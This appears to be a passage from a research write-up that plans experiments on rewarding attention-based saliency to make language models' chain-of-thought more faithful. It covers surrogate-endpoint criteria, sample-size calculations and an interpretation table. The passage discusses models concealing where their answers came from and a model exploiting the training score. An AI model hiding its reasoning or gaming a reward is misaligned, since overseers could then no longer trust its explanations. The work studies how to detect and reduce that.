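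*Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* describes a well-known weakness of the fourth condition. Something else may affect both the surrogate and the outcome, and comparing cases with equal surrogate values is not the same as controlling the surrogate in an experiment. Problem difficulty is an obvious candidate. On a hard problem the model needs its text, which raises saliency, and it may also be less able to hide where its answer came from. Comparing traces with equal saliency could then match easy problems from one arm with hard problems from the other. Small experiments also pass too easily, because a real remaining effect of training may not reach statistical significance. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a 2024 checklist, calls Prentice's criteria "conceptually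 important but of limited usefulness in practice".

Later methods combine many trials. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, distinguish how well a surrogate predicts outcomes for individual patients from how well the treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome across trials. Here, each trace corresponds to a patient, and each comparison of saliency training with its baseline corresponds to a trial. Researchers could repeat the comparison with different models, tasks and reward strengths, then plot the change in faithfulness against the change in saliency. If the points lie close to a rising line, the change in saliency is a good predictor of training's effect on faithfulness. The same plot gives a surrogate threshold effect, the smallest rise in saliency that reliably predicts some rise in faithfulness. Repeating the comparison takes far more computation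 than running it once, so it is sensible to check Prentice's conditions first.

### How many prompts and training runs?

AtManRL's gain in hint verbalization over its length baselines was 5.7 to 7.7 percentage points, so a new experiment should be able to detect a rise of about 6 points. Suppose the rate is 40% in one arm and 46% in the other. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each arm needs

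$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.40 \times 0.60 + 0.46 \times 0.54)}{(0.46 - 0.40)^2} \approx 1{,}064$$

cases in which the model follows the hint. If it follows a quarter of the hints, this takes about 4,260 prompts per arm. A quarter is realistic, since adding a cue made the cued answer 21 to 46 percentage points more common in Lewis-Lim and colleagues' original models.

Showing that disclosure did not change is harder, because with 1,064 cases per arm, the 95% confidence interval extends about 4 points either side of the measured difference. A measured difference of zero would still be compatible with a true rise of about 4 points.

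The calculation also treats each arm as a single model. Training involves random choices, and two runs with the same reward can produce models that disclose hints at different rates. More prompts measure each model more precisely, but they can't show whether another run would have given the same result. If the true rates vary between runs with a standard deviation σ, the number of runs per arm is roughly

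$$k = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(2\sigma^2 + 0.488/n)}{0.06^2}.$$

With σ at 3 percentage points and 1,064 cases per run, k is 4.9, which means five runs per arm. Doubling the number of prompts lowers k only to 4.4. Seven runs per arm would be safer, since researchers would have to estimate σ from a few runs. Zhou and colleagues used three runs for one of their models, which would be enough here only if σ were about 2 points or less. A small pilot could measure σ before the main experiment.

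The experiment needs 40 runs per model: seven for each of the outcome, saliency, shuffled and direct arms, and two for each of six length penalties. This is feasible for small models, since Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained theirs on two GPUs. The saliency runs would take more compute, because AtManRL fits a mask in 200 steps for every response.

### What each result would mean

Researchers should write down how they would interpret each pattern before training, so that they can't choose the most favorable test afterwards. "Saliency" in the table means the score from the second attribution method.

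| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Saliency, description and prediction all rise above the length and shuffled arms | The reward works for these models and tasks; Prentice's conditions help show whether saliency is the reason |
| Saliency rises, description is unchanged | Answers depend more on the text, but the text is no more accurate; saliency fails as a reward |
| Saliency rises, description gets worse | The surrogate paradox: the reward does harm |
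| The score used in training rises, saliency doesn't | The model exploited the scoring method |
| Description rises no more than in length arms with equally long traces | A length penalty would do the same job with less computation |
| Description rises equally in the shuffled arm | Something other than the content of the saliency score caused the gain |
| Description rises, saliency doesn't | The reward helped by some other route, so saliency is not a valid measure of the gain |
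| Disclosure of hints rises, prediction doesn't | The gain may be limited to hints, or the answers may have become less consistent |
| Description doesn't rise in any arm, including the direct one | Inconclusive: the training or the tests may be too weak |

The second row would be the clearest evidence against using saliency as a reward, provided the direct arm improved on the same tests and the confidence interval excluded any rise large enough to matter. Saliency could still be useful for finding text in a finished trace that the model didn't use. If the unchanged result came only from hard problems, it would be weak evidence, because the model already needed its text to solve them.
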